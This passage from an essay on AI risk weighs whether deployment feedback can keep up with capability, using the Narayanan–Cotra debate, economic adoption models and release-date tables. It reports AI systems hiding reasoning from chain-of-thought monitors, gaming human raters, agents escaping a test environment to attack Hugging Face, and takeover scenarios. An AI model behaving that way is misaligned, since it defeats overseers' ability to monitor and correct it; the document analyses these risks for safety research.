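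Kapoor and Narayanan reply that other bottlenecks could remain, including the need for data from real-world experiments. If AI made half of the research process a hundred times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole process would be only about twice as fast.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

Narayanan told Cotra that the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world ability wholly or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. He would be equally impressed by an agent that shopped reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. He said it would be "a big shift" if a general assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 and handled email and flights well enough that he wanted to use it.

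Evidence from inside AI companies would also substantially change his views. When Cotra asked him to imagine seeing staff defer to AI across many kinds of work, with systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money, he called this "really strong evidence". Anthropic's heavy internal use of Model 2 for coding and agent work is partial evidence of this kind, although coding is the field where even Reed expects laboratory practice to succeed.

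Narayanan also named conditions for slowing down. If attackers gained on defenders in cybersecurity as models improved, he would consider where to slow down. If a controlled trial showed that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox, he could support "some version of a pause", unless models anyone can download were just as capable. By May 2026, he and Kapoor estimated that those models were only months behind the best closed ones, and they concluded that restricting access could gain a few months at most.

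## The view that capability outruns experience

Ajeya Cotra, who questioned Narayanan in the Asterisk conversation, agrees with him that the most cautious professions will take a long time to hand their work to AI. But she doubts that society will learn enough in the meantime, because the systems that worry her most may develop where the public cannot use them. People who share this worry often treat three separate claims as one: feedback from real use comes too late, it is distorted, and it does not help with some harms because the first failure is irreversible.

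All three problems can happen to the firm with the invoice model. Feedback is late if the firm discovers the double payments after the next model is on sale. It is distorted if the model has learned to label duplicate payments so that they pass the firm's checks. And if one night's payments bankrupt the firm, only others can use the lesson.

These problems also have different remedies. A developer can address late feedback by waiting longer between releases, and perhaps by getting people to adopt each model sooner. Neither step fixes distorted feedback, because more customers and more time may only produce more misleading evidence. If a harm is irreversible, the developer needs evidence from something other than the harm itself.

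### Late feedback

Cotra worried that AI companies would use their models mainly for research on better AI and better chips. In the scenario she discussed with Narayanan, a company would sell enough to keep investors interested but would not bother to build an excellent personal assistant, because that would be much easier once AI had sped up its research. The outside world would see modest products while capability grew inside the company, and would feel most of the effects at the end. She thought there was a good chance this would happen within "a short few years".

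For capability to outrun experience, AI would have to get around Narayanan's speed limit, and Cotra suggested how it might. A model that had practised ten million times on video games might need only ten thousand long examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. These numbers were illustrative. She also suspected that unreliable agents lack only one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. If models reached human level at those, they might become reliable without years of practice in real accounts departments. She hoped, though, that AI would turn out to need billions of examples for each job, because harms would then appear first in small forms and people would have many chances to fix them.

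Narayanan thought the scenario unlikely and predicted that AI would affect the rest of the world gradually, whatever happened inside AI companies. Cotra replied that they were asking different questions. Narayanan's evidence about hospitals and law firms concerns how long it takes to automate the last job. She was asking where the first explosive use would occur, which depends on the quickest adopter, who may be a criminal or an AI company. Both can be right, because automating every job could take decades even if a disaster came in the third year.

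OpenAI has since provided some evidence on Cotra's scenario. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. The heavy research use that Cotra described has arrived, but OpenAI has not neglected its products as she feared. It spent the same year urging countries to adopt them.

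In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that, judging by internal results, he strongly expected that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety requirements that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Amodei's proposed speed limits respond to a similar worry.

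The warning carries weight because it comes from a company that has built its safety approach around learning from deployment. But Pachocki was writing about what researchers can verify, not about slow adoption by customers. He also saw a reason for speed, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. Kahn called this circular, since it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki's most urgent example, however, does not require a stronger model. He wrote that there is a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best models available now, and slow adopters such as hospitals may miss it.

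Feedback can also come late because a harm develops slowly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives the example of leaded petrol in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). It made engines run more smoothly, but only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the damage to people. Drivers had already adopted it widely, and faster adoption would have harmed more people without making the damage appear much sooner in any one of them.

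### Distorted feedback

Wentworth's main concern is that people often fix the visible symptoms of a problem and leave the underlying fault in place. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so it fails silently. The executive sees steady improvement, but the software works no better for customers.

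In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI models, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings. He thinks this corrects many faults but also favours any that raters regularly overlook. The model does not have to intend to deceive anybody, so the problem can arise in weak models too. It damages the learning loop at the step where people recognise failures, because the failures continue but fewer people notice them.

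Wentworth considers the objection that large organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that a disaster usually exposes the problem eventually, and that twentieth-century disasters were not big enough to kill everyone. His argument therefore depends on irreversibility. Distortion alone would make developers learn late and painfully, as organisations often do, and it would be fatal only if the disaster left nobody to learn from it.

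People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works, and publishes the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Users would be satisfied and the safety record would be excellent until somebody found out that it could. Real use can sometimes reveal problems nobody thought to ask about, as it did with GPT-3 and medical spam, but only because spammers were already sending it.

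Developers' published safety policies include few commitments to look for unexpected risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised.

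OpenAI's reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The company has aimed not to train them on how those thoughts look, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there.

Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He hopes to repair the method, partly by adding monitors that read a model's internal activity. Until he succeeds, developers will see less of what their models do as the models grow stronger.

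### Irreversible failures

Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because engineers studied accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that this feedback disappears if the accident is irreversible or global, and they give AI-enabled biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous systems as examples.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, made the fullest recent case for this view in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026). He compares superintelligence to space probes, which engineers cannot visit to repair. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982, an update meant to preserve the lander's battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive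 corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

A developer's power to change or withdraw a model after release is one such correction channel. OpenAI can use it against spammers, and it would work for the double payments. It would not work against a model that had copied itself to computers elsewhere, and it would not help the victims of an engineered disease.

Yudkowsky also describes the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and built up over eleven months, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, exact knowledge of the relevant physics and years of preparation, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness. He argues that AI developers are in a worse position, because they understand their models far less well than NASA understood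 space.

Developers can learn only from experiments that people survive, and therefore only from AI too weak to kill everyone. An AI that reasons correctly will know whether it is that weak. Yudkowsky likens relying on such experiments to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that making failures rare may not be enough if people use a model on a very large scale. A model that fails once in ten million tasks will fail about ten times in a hundred million. The developer can study those ten failures if they are double payments, but if any one of them is irreversible, heavy use brings the disaster closer. The paper adds that a system able to copy itself could spread a single failure to many others.

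### How much weaker models can teach

A failure that would be final may still be unlikely. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, observes that a sip from a new bottle of water is a "critical try" too, because anyone who drinks poison may not get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. He also notes that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They do so by practising in safer settings that resemble the dangerous one closely enough. The question for AI is whether such settings exist.

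Carlsmith defines the dangerous point as the moment when AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. A single system might have this advantage, or several might have it only if they worked together. Several might also disempower people without coordinating, if each sought power for itself within a short enough period. The timing matters because people may be able to contain an agent that escapes in January before another escapes in July, but if both escape in the same week, people have no time to learn from the first escape before the second.

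He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever having such an advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Preventing a group of AIs from having it is harder, especially once companies and armies depend on them. Slow adoption would therefore delay one route to disaster, since AI systems have less power to combine if fewer institutions have given them control. Slow adoption gives less protection against systems that can break in.

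Critics of the one-try argument mostly accept that some tries will be critical, but dispute how much people can learn beforehand. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who replied beneath Yudkowsky's post, thinks there is some chance of irreversible catastrophe at each level of capability, and that work on weaker systems can substantially reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI passes through ten levels with a 2% risk at each. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If preparation halves the risk at every level, the total falls to just under 10%. Marks says how much preparation helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Short release intervals leave people less time to learn from each system, and large steps between models make what they learn less applicable to the next one.

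Yudkowsky argues that earlier models don't teach enough, though he doesn't deny that they teach something. Neither his analogies nor Marks's reply can settle whether they teach enough. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes a middle position, accepting that an AI takeover is plausible but rejecting Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

Some researchers have become more optimistic after several years of working with real models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought existing methods would be enough. He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far advanced smoothly. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with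 their models.

Leike also warned that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. By September, Pachocki was writing that models were becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. Weeks earlier, according to Kahn, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some training in response. A developer could still learn from this failure, so it is evidence that warnings can come before an irreversible disaster. It also shows that containment can fail in a setting meant to make learning safe.

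### Threats without a visible run-up

Narayanan also objected that if a danger may arrive with no observable build-up, no evidence can count against it, and it could justify any precaution. He called such reasoning structurally similar to saying that "aliens might land here tomorrow without warning", though he did not claim that the two dangers were equally plausible. He wanted people who call for intervention to name something continuous that others could measure in the real world.

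Carlsmith's bottle of water example answers part of this objection. Irreversibility does not justify a precaution by itself; there must also be some reason to think failure is reasonably likely. Advocates of precaution have offered such reasons, including the weakening of monitoring that Pachocki reported, and others can check them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's description of catastrophic misalignment as "speculative". By this they mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter, as astronomers settle whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. The paper compares AI to nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and more observation will not remove it. If that is right, waiting for certainty is also risky. The comparison doesn't settle how much precaution to take, which is what Narayanan wanted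 a measurement for.

Narayanan's belief in continuity is not wholly based on evidence. He told Cotra that he expected continuous progress partly by default and partly because people could structure research to make it so. He added that policy would be in a very bad place without this assumption, which is a reason to want warning signs but does not make them more likely to appear.

In Cotra's scenario, the danger builds up inside AI companies, so she wanted outsiders to see the results of internal trials that compare staff working with and without AI. She also wanted them to see logs and surveys that could reveal the deference to AI that Narayanan had said would change his views. Narayanan strongly supported this and said it was itself a way to achieve continuity. He also thought it restricted companies much less than a ban on open-weight models would, and he asked why anyone would pursue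 the more restrictive measure if they could not obtain the less restrictive one. Cotra agreed that measurement and transparency could show which of their two views of the world was right.

Cotra returned to the idea in an interview published in February 2026 by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She wanted researchers to measure whether, how and why AI speeds up AI research. In one early trial, the evaluation group METR found that AI slowed software developers down. Cotra did not expect that result to last, but she was glad that somebody had begun collecting the data.

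OpenAI's figures on agent-workdays are a voluntary step in this direction, but the company chose what to measure and when to publish. That same week, according to Kahn, evidence emerged that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. California's SB-53 goes further by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal deployment, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company breaches its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a breach, and they found many of the companies' commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them.

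## How much use it takes to learn about a harm

How much people can learn from today's AI models depends partly on how much they use them. Economists give different advice on how much to use a technology that may be harmful, because they make different assumptions about how people discover the harms. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harms by using the technology, so uncertainty is often a reason to adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that harms come to light over time, however few people use the technology, so uncertainty is a reason to wait.

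### Learning by using

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models the adoption of a technology over two periods. In each period, an authority acting for society chooses an adoption rate x, from 0 (nobody uses the technology) to 1 (everybody does). The technology is either harmful or harmless, and the authority initially believes it is harmful with probability m. If it is harmful, the authority discovers this in the first period with probability x, and there are no false alarms.

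Suppose m is 0.3, and picture a thousand technologies of which 300 are harmful. If adoption is 0.1, 30 of the harmful ones reveal themselves and 970 technologies stay quiet, including the other 270 harmful ones. The chance that a quiet technology is harmful is then 270 in 970, or about 0.28, which is hardly lower than at the start. If adoption is 0.9, 270 reveal themselves and only 30 of the 730 quiet ones are harmful, or about 0.04. In general, a quiet first period lowers the estimate from m to

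m(1 − x) / (m(1 − x) + 1 − m).

The authority sees no harm in either case, but only in the second case is that good evidence of safety.

The authority's best choice depends on whether it can reverse adoption. Let b be the benefit of full adoption for one period, d > b the damage if the technology is harmful, and δ < 1 the weight the authority gives to the second period. If it can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth b − md on average. By the second period the authority knows whether the technology is harmful and withdraws it if so, which adds δ(1 − m)b on average. The total is positive when m is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

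With a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and δ of 0.9, that cutoff is about 0.49. Without the prospect of learning, it would be b/d, or 0.33. An authority that sees a 40% chance of harm should therefore adopt the technology, because it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.54 in the second. Gans finds that in the reversible case, either full adoption or none is always best.

The January 2024 review copy has d − δb in the denominator of this cutoff, although its own derivation leads to d + δb. With the same numbers, the misprinted formula gives a cutoff of 0.90, and an authority that followed it when m was 0.6 would lose 0.44 on average. Even with the correction, learning by use generally favours faster adoption, more so when people can reverse it, and Gans (2025) repeated this conclusion in the article's published version.

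If adoption is irreversible, the second period's rate cannot fall below the first's. Adopting everywhere at once still reveals whether the technology is harmful, but too late for anyone to act on it, so the best first step is often partial adoption. The printed formula for the size of that step also doesn't match the payoff it is derived from, but one can maximise that payoff directly. With the same benefit, damage and δ, the chance to learn lowers the best first-period rate from full adoption to about 0.59 if the authority puts the chance of harm at 30%, and raises it from zero to about 0.46 at 35%. At 40%, the best rate is zero even with the chance to learn.

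Gans also considers spending on ways to limit the damage, such as better cyber defences. Such protection gives a society less reason to rush adoption in order to find a harm. When adoption is reversible, early learning is worth δm(d − b) per unit of adoption, the net loss the authority can expect to avoid later. If mitigation cuts the damage in the example from 3 to 2, the value of learning halves.

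### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman, both of MIT, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may bring a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant average rate λ, no matter how many sectors have switched. The estimated chance that one is coming still falls while nothing happens, and it follows Gans's formula exactly if we replace x with the chance that the disaster would already have struck. Unlike x, this chance rises with time alone.

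In their example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 10 years without a disaster, the estimated probability falls to about 13%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%. If a disaster comes, half of the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it, and the damage is between one and five times what a sector produces. If the new technology makes output grow by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the best path then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

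If output grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because they assume that damage rises with capability, so faster improvement means more harm if the technology goes wrong. Less is also lost by waiting when the gains keep growing. If the possible damage in a sector is smaller than what the sector produces, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption. In either case, private firms will tend to move too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

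Acemoglu and Lensman chose their assumption about learning "for simplicity", and thought it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse or safe use, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. Gans calls the kind of learning they assume "lab learning". He thinks it works when conditions in the laboratory match those outside, as they roughly do for drugs and building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A trial might show that students lose motivation when AI can write their essays, but not how schools would adapt over the following years. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers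 as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

The disagreement is therefore about facts, and the answer probably differs from harm to harm. Experts can test whether a model helps with building a weapon without selling the model to anyone, so it is useful to wait for those tests. But such tests cannot teach experts how accounts departments will behave once their staff stop checking payments.

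Some harms appear only after a technology has been used both widely and for a long time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow people to learn both by scaling a technology up and by letting time pass, but they do not assume that the two kinds of evidence together reveal the whole truth. A slow harm like the damage from leaded petrol might not show up in a year of wide use or in a ten-year trial at a few firms, yet still show up after ten years of wide use.

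Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator caps how far a company may scale the technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company has learned or how much it likes risk. The intuition is that a company that stays below the cap has usually seen bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping, and slowing down for either reason helps society. The regulator should therefore never penalise a company for going slower. The proof does not show where to set the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

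### Why a billion chats may prove little

Gans's x is a deliberate simplification. If 10% of firms let a model pay their invoices, the chance of discovering a flaw may be far higher than 10% or close to zero, depending on how often the flaw appears, so estimating that chance requires counting uses.

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it for a task. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, n uses without a failure are good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so after n uses without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. By the same calculation, a flaw that causes a failure with probability p has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in about 3/p uses.

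Testers can feasibly run enough trials to rule out fairly common failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 299 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% in tests where people try to provoke harmful answers. That is fewer than the 520 requests in AdvBench, a common collection of harmful requests. But the number needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million uses without a failure.

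How rare a failure has to be is a political question that governments have mostly left open. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has yet set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has a standard of one in a billion. Without other evidence, it would take about three billion uses with no failures to support that rate.

A popular chatbot can collect uses on that scale, but the rule applies only to the kind of use that people have counted. Suppose users hold a billion chats with a model and nobody reports a serious failure. The average failure rate is then probably below three in a billion. But if one chat in ten million involved paying invoices, the record contains only a hundred such chats, and a hundred chats without a failure show only that the failure rate for invoices is probably below about 3%. If just two of those chats involved a corrected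 invoice, the record is compatible, at the same confidence, with a model that pays more than three quarters of corrected invoices twice.

Ten times as many chats with the same mix would include about twenty corrected invoices and lower the limit to about 14%. A test with 300 corrected invoices would lower it to 1%. Direct testing is therefore the better way to check for a suspected flaw, and public use remains useful for finding flaws that nobody has thought to test for.

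The rule of three also assumes that each use is a separate trial and that somebody notices every failure. A firm that processes the same supplier's invoice a thousand times learns little more than it would from processing it once. If only one failure in ten reaches the developer, n uses with no reported failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 30/n.

A developer may also want to know how likely the next use is to produce a kind of failure it has never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure for limiting this probability before release. The developer runs the model on independent inputs, checks each output for a failure, and decides whether any failure belongs to a known class. This can work because the chance that the next case is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly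 once divided by the number of cases, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 10,000 sessions produced twenty kinds of failure that each appeared once, about one further session in 500 should produce a new kind. The estimate holds for inputs like those in the test, so it may badly understate the chance of new kinds of failure once customers use the model for other work.

These calculations favour small, well-chosen trials over mass adoption. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, similarly recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. This is more cautious than the full adoption he found best in the reversible case, where the chance of discovery rises only in step with adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either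 allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They show that a tax on the harm would work less well, because developers differ in how risky they believe their systems are and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

### Feedback lag and release interval

Counting uses also gives a rough estimate of the feedback lag. Suppose an invoice model pays twice on one corrected invoice in a thousand. It takes about 3,000 corrected invoices to be fairly sure of seeing the flaw. If twenty firms use the model and each receives 25 corrected invoices a month, that takes six months. If it takes another four months for somebody to trace a double payment to the model and report it, and two more for the developer to make a fix, the lag is 12 months. A developer that releases a new model every three months will have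 released four newer models by then.

If two thousand firms use the model, they process 3,000 corrected invoices in about two days. The lag falls to about six months, because tracing, reporting and fixing still take time, and two newer models come out in the meantime. (The lag might fall further, because more double payments would make the pattern easier to spot.) With only twenty firms, the developer could achieve the same ratio of lag to release interval by releasing a model every six months instead of every three, which would expose far fewer firms to the flaw.

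Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published a general form of this comparison, which they call control lag:

τ(capability) < τ(response).

The left side is the typical interval between consequential changes to the AI systems in use, and the right side is the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. Consequential changes include new releases, but a company can also change an existing model's effects by using it on a larger scale or connecting it to new tools, for example by giving an invoice model access to the payroll.

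Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the inequality does not by itself show that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a company can postpone deployment until its response is ready. The size of the changes matters as well as their frequency. Four small updates that share one flaw may all need the same repair, in which case a ratio of four would be inconvenient but not dangerous. The ratio is more worrying when each model has its own flaws, because the developer is then always repairing a model that most customers have stopped using.

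The release interval and the lag may also affect each other. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm that expects AI to improve quickly may do better to wait, or to run a small pilot, than to install today's model fully. This is the case when the firm would have to rebuild much of its installation to benefit from the next model, and when what it learns in a pilot carries over. If installed systems pick up improvements automatically, the firm gains by deploying at once. Where the effect is strong, a developer that shortens its release interval will also slow the adoption that reveals its models' flaws, and so lengthen the lag. Its customers would have good reasons to wait, and urging them to hurry would not change those reasons.

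### When the successor is more dangerous

In Gans's calculation, an authority observes a technology in the first period and decides about the same technology in the second, whereas a developer observes one model and then decides about another. This difference is the calculation's most important omission, because it can make a record of little or no observed harm much less reassuring.

In the first example, 90% adoption and no sign of harm lowered the estimate from 0.3 to 0.04. A successor might be like the model people have used, or it might differ enough to make the old record irrelevant, which would return the estimate to 0.3. If the chances of these are 70% and 30%, the estimate for the successor is about 0.12, three times the estimate for its predecessor. Even if everyone had used the old model and it had proved harmless, the estimate for the successor could not fall below 0.09. Only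 evidence about the successor itself could lower it further. If greater capability also makes an unfamiliar model more likely to be harmful, say with a probability of 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.12 to about 0.18.

Acemoglu and Lensman partly correct this, since the damage in their model grows as the technology improves. But they still treat the chance of disaster as a fixed property of the technology, so years without a disaster under an early version make people more confident about every later one.

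In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, allows the danger itself to rise. Gan separates the risk of operating a model, which accumulates each month it is in use, from the risk of moving to a stronger model whose properties are unknown. Slowing down adds months of the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the extra time to learn how to make models safer. Using the current model can provide evidence about the first risk, but the second comes from a model that nobody has used.

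Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. It uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of losing control of AI if nobody slows down, with three quarters of the danger in the last three months. The chance of losing control is therefore about 29% in the first 15 months and, if nothing has gone wrong by then, about 65% in the last three. An observer who took 15 quiet months as a sign of safety would be most confident just before the most dangerous period.

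These figures illustrate one set of judgements and are not estimates. Gan notes that in surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of such an outcome is between 5% and 10%. If the total were 10%, the same pattern would give about 3% for the first 15 months and 8% for the last three. The lesson about quiet periods does not require a high total, but it does depend on Gan's assumption that danger rises steeply with capability.

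Gan's equations do allow for learning from deployment. In the scenario, half of a company's usual progress in safety needs no dedicated computing power, and his example is what the company learns by studying models already in use. He assumes that such knowledge protects every later model equally well, though he also considers what happens if it loses value as capability advances. If each new model makes a lesson 20% less useful, a lesson that arrives one model late keeps 80% of its value, and one that arrives four models late keeps about 41%. The ratio of feedback lag to the time between releases would then determine how much a developer learns as well as when.

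None of these calculations separates what a company uses internally from what it sells. Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest, because the company in their model may know more than the regulator, but they measure development and deployment on a single scale, and a release gap requires a separate scale for each.

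## Release intervals and the time organisations need to adopt

The invoice example assumed that a developer releases a new model every three months, but OpenAI and Anthropic now usually release models more often. The time organisations need to adopt a model is harder to establish, because estimates of the share of firms using AI range from under a fifth to over two thirds across surveys with slightly different questions.

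### Release and retirement dates

The table shows when the strongest general models, and some of Google's cheaper Flash models, became available through each developer's API. The dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* and published shutdown dates, Google's release notes, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's latest notes. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists no release dates, so its 2026 dates are inferred from the earliest retirement dates of current models, which appear to fall one year after release. Anthropic's 2025 rows give only the month in the model's full name. A dash means the developer has set no firm withdrawal date.

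| Developer | Model | Released | Withdrawn from the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (preview) | 27 Feb 2025 | Retirement announced 14 Apr 2025 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | – |
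| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | By 17 Nov 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | – |
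| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 (experimental) | Requests go to 3.8 Flash from 1 Dec 2026 |
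| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 19 Feb 2026 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Requests go to 3.6 Flash from 8 Oct 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | Requests go to 3.8 Flash from 8 Oct 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | Requests go to Carbon from 15 Dec 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 Nov 2026 | – |

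OpenAI released nine successors to GPT-4.5 in under 21 months, or about one every ten weeks. The shortest interval was four weeks and the longest sixteen. Anthropic's Opus models came out roughly every three months in 2025 and every eight weeks between February and September 2026. Including the Fable models, Anthropic released a top-tier model about every six weeks in 2026.

Google's releases were less regular. Almost eight months passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, but Carbon followed four weeks later. In July, 9to5Google was still waiting for a Gemini 3.5 Pro (*Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, teases Gemini 4*, 2026), but Google's next top model was Argon. Meanwhile, Google released four versions of Flash, the last two only three weeks apart.

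Anthropic withdraws its models after 12 to 14 months. GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down, and o3 for nearly 20. Google sometimes replaces models much sooner. Eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, it began sending that model's requests to its successor.

Safety delays had not lengthened these intervals by early December 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. But OpenAI released two smaller models of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. By 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public waited at most eleven weeks between Astra models, close to OpenAI's average. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra removed an intermediate model, so customers may have faced a larger step.

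Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, compared with twelve weeks for the previous interval. It postponed the first stage of training its next model until January, which can affect only later releases. Google's eight-month gap between releases was the longest of the year, but Google does not connect it to safety in its release notes.

### What the adoption figures count

Paying for AI is the easiest kind of adoption to measure. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses and whose customers may buy new software sooner than most firms.

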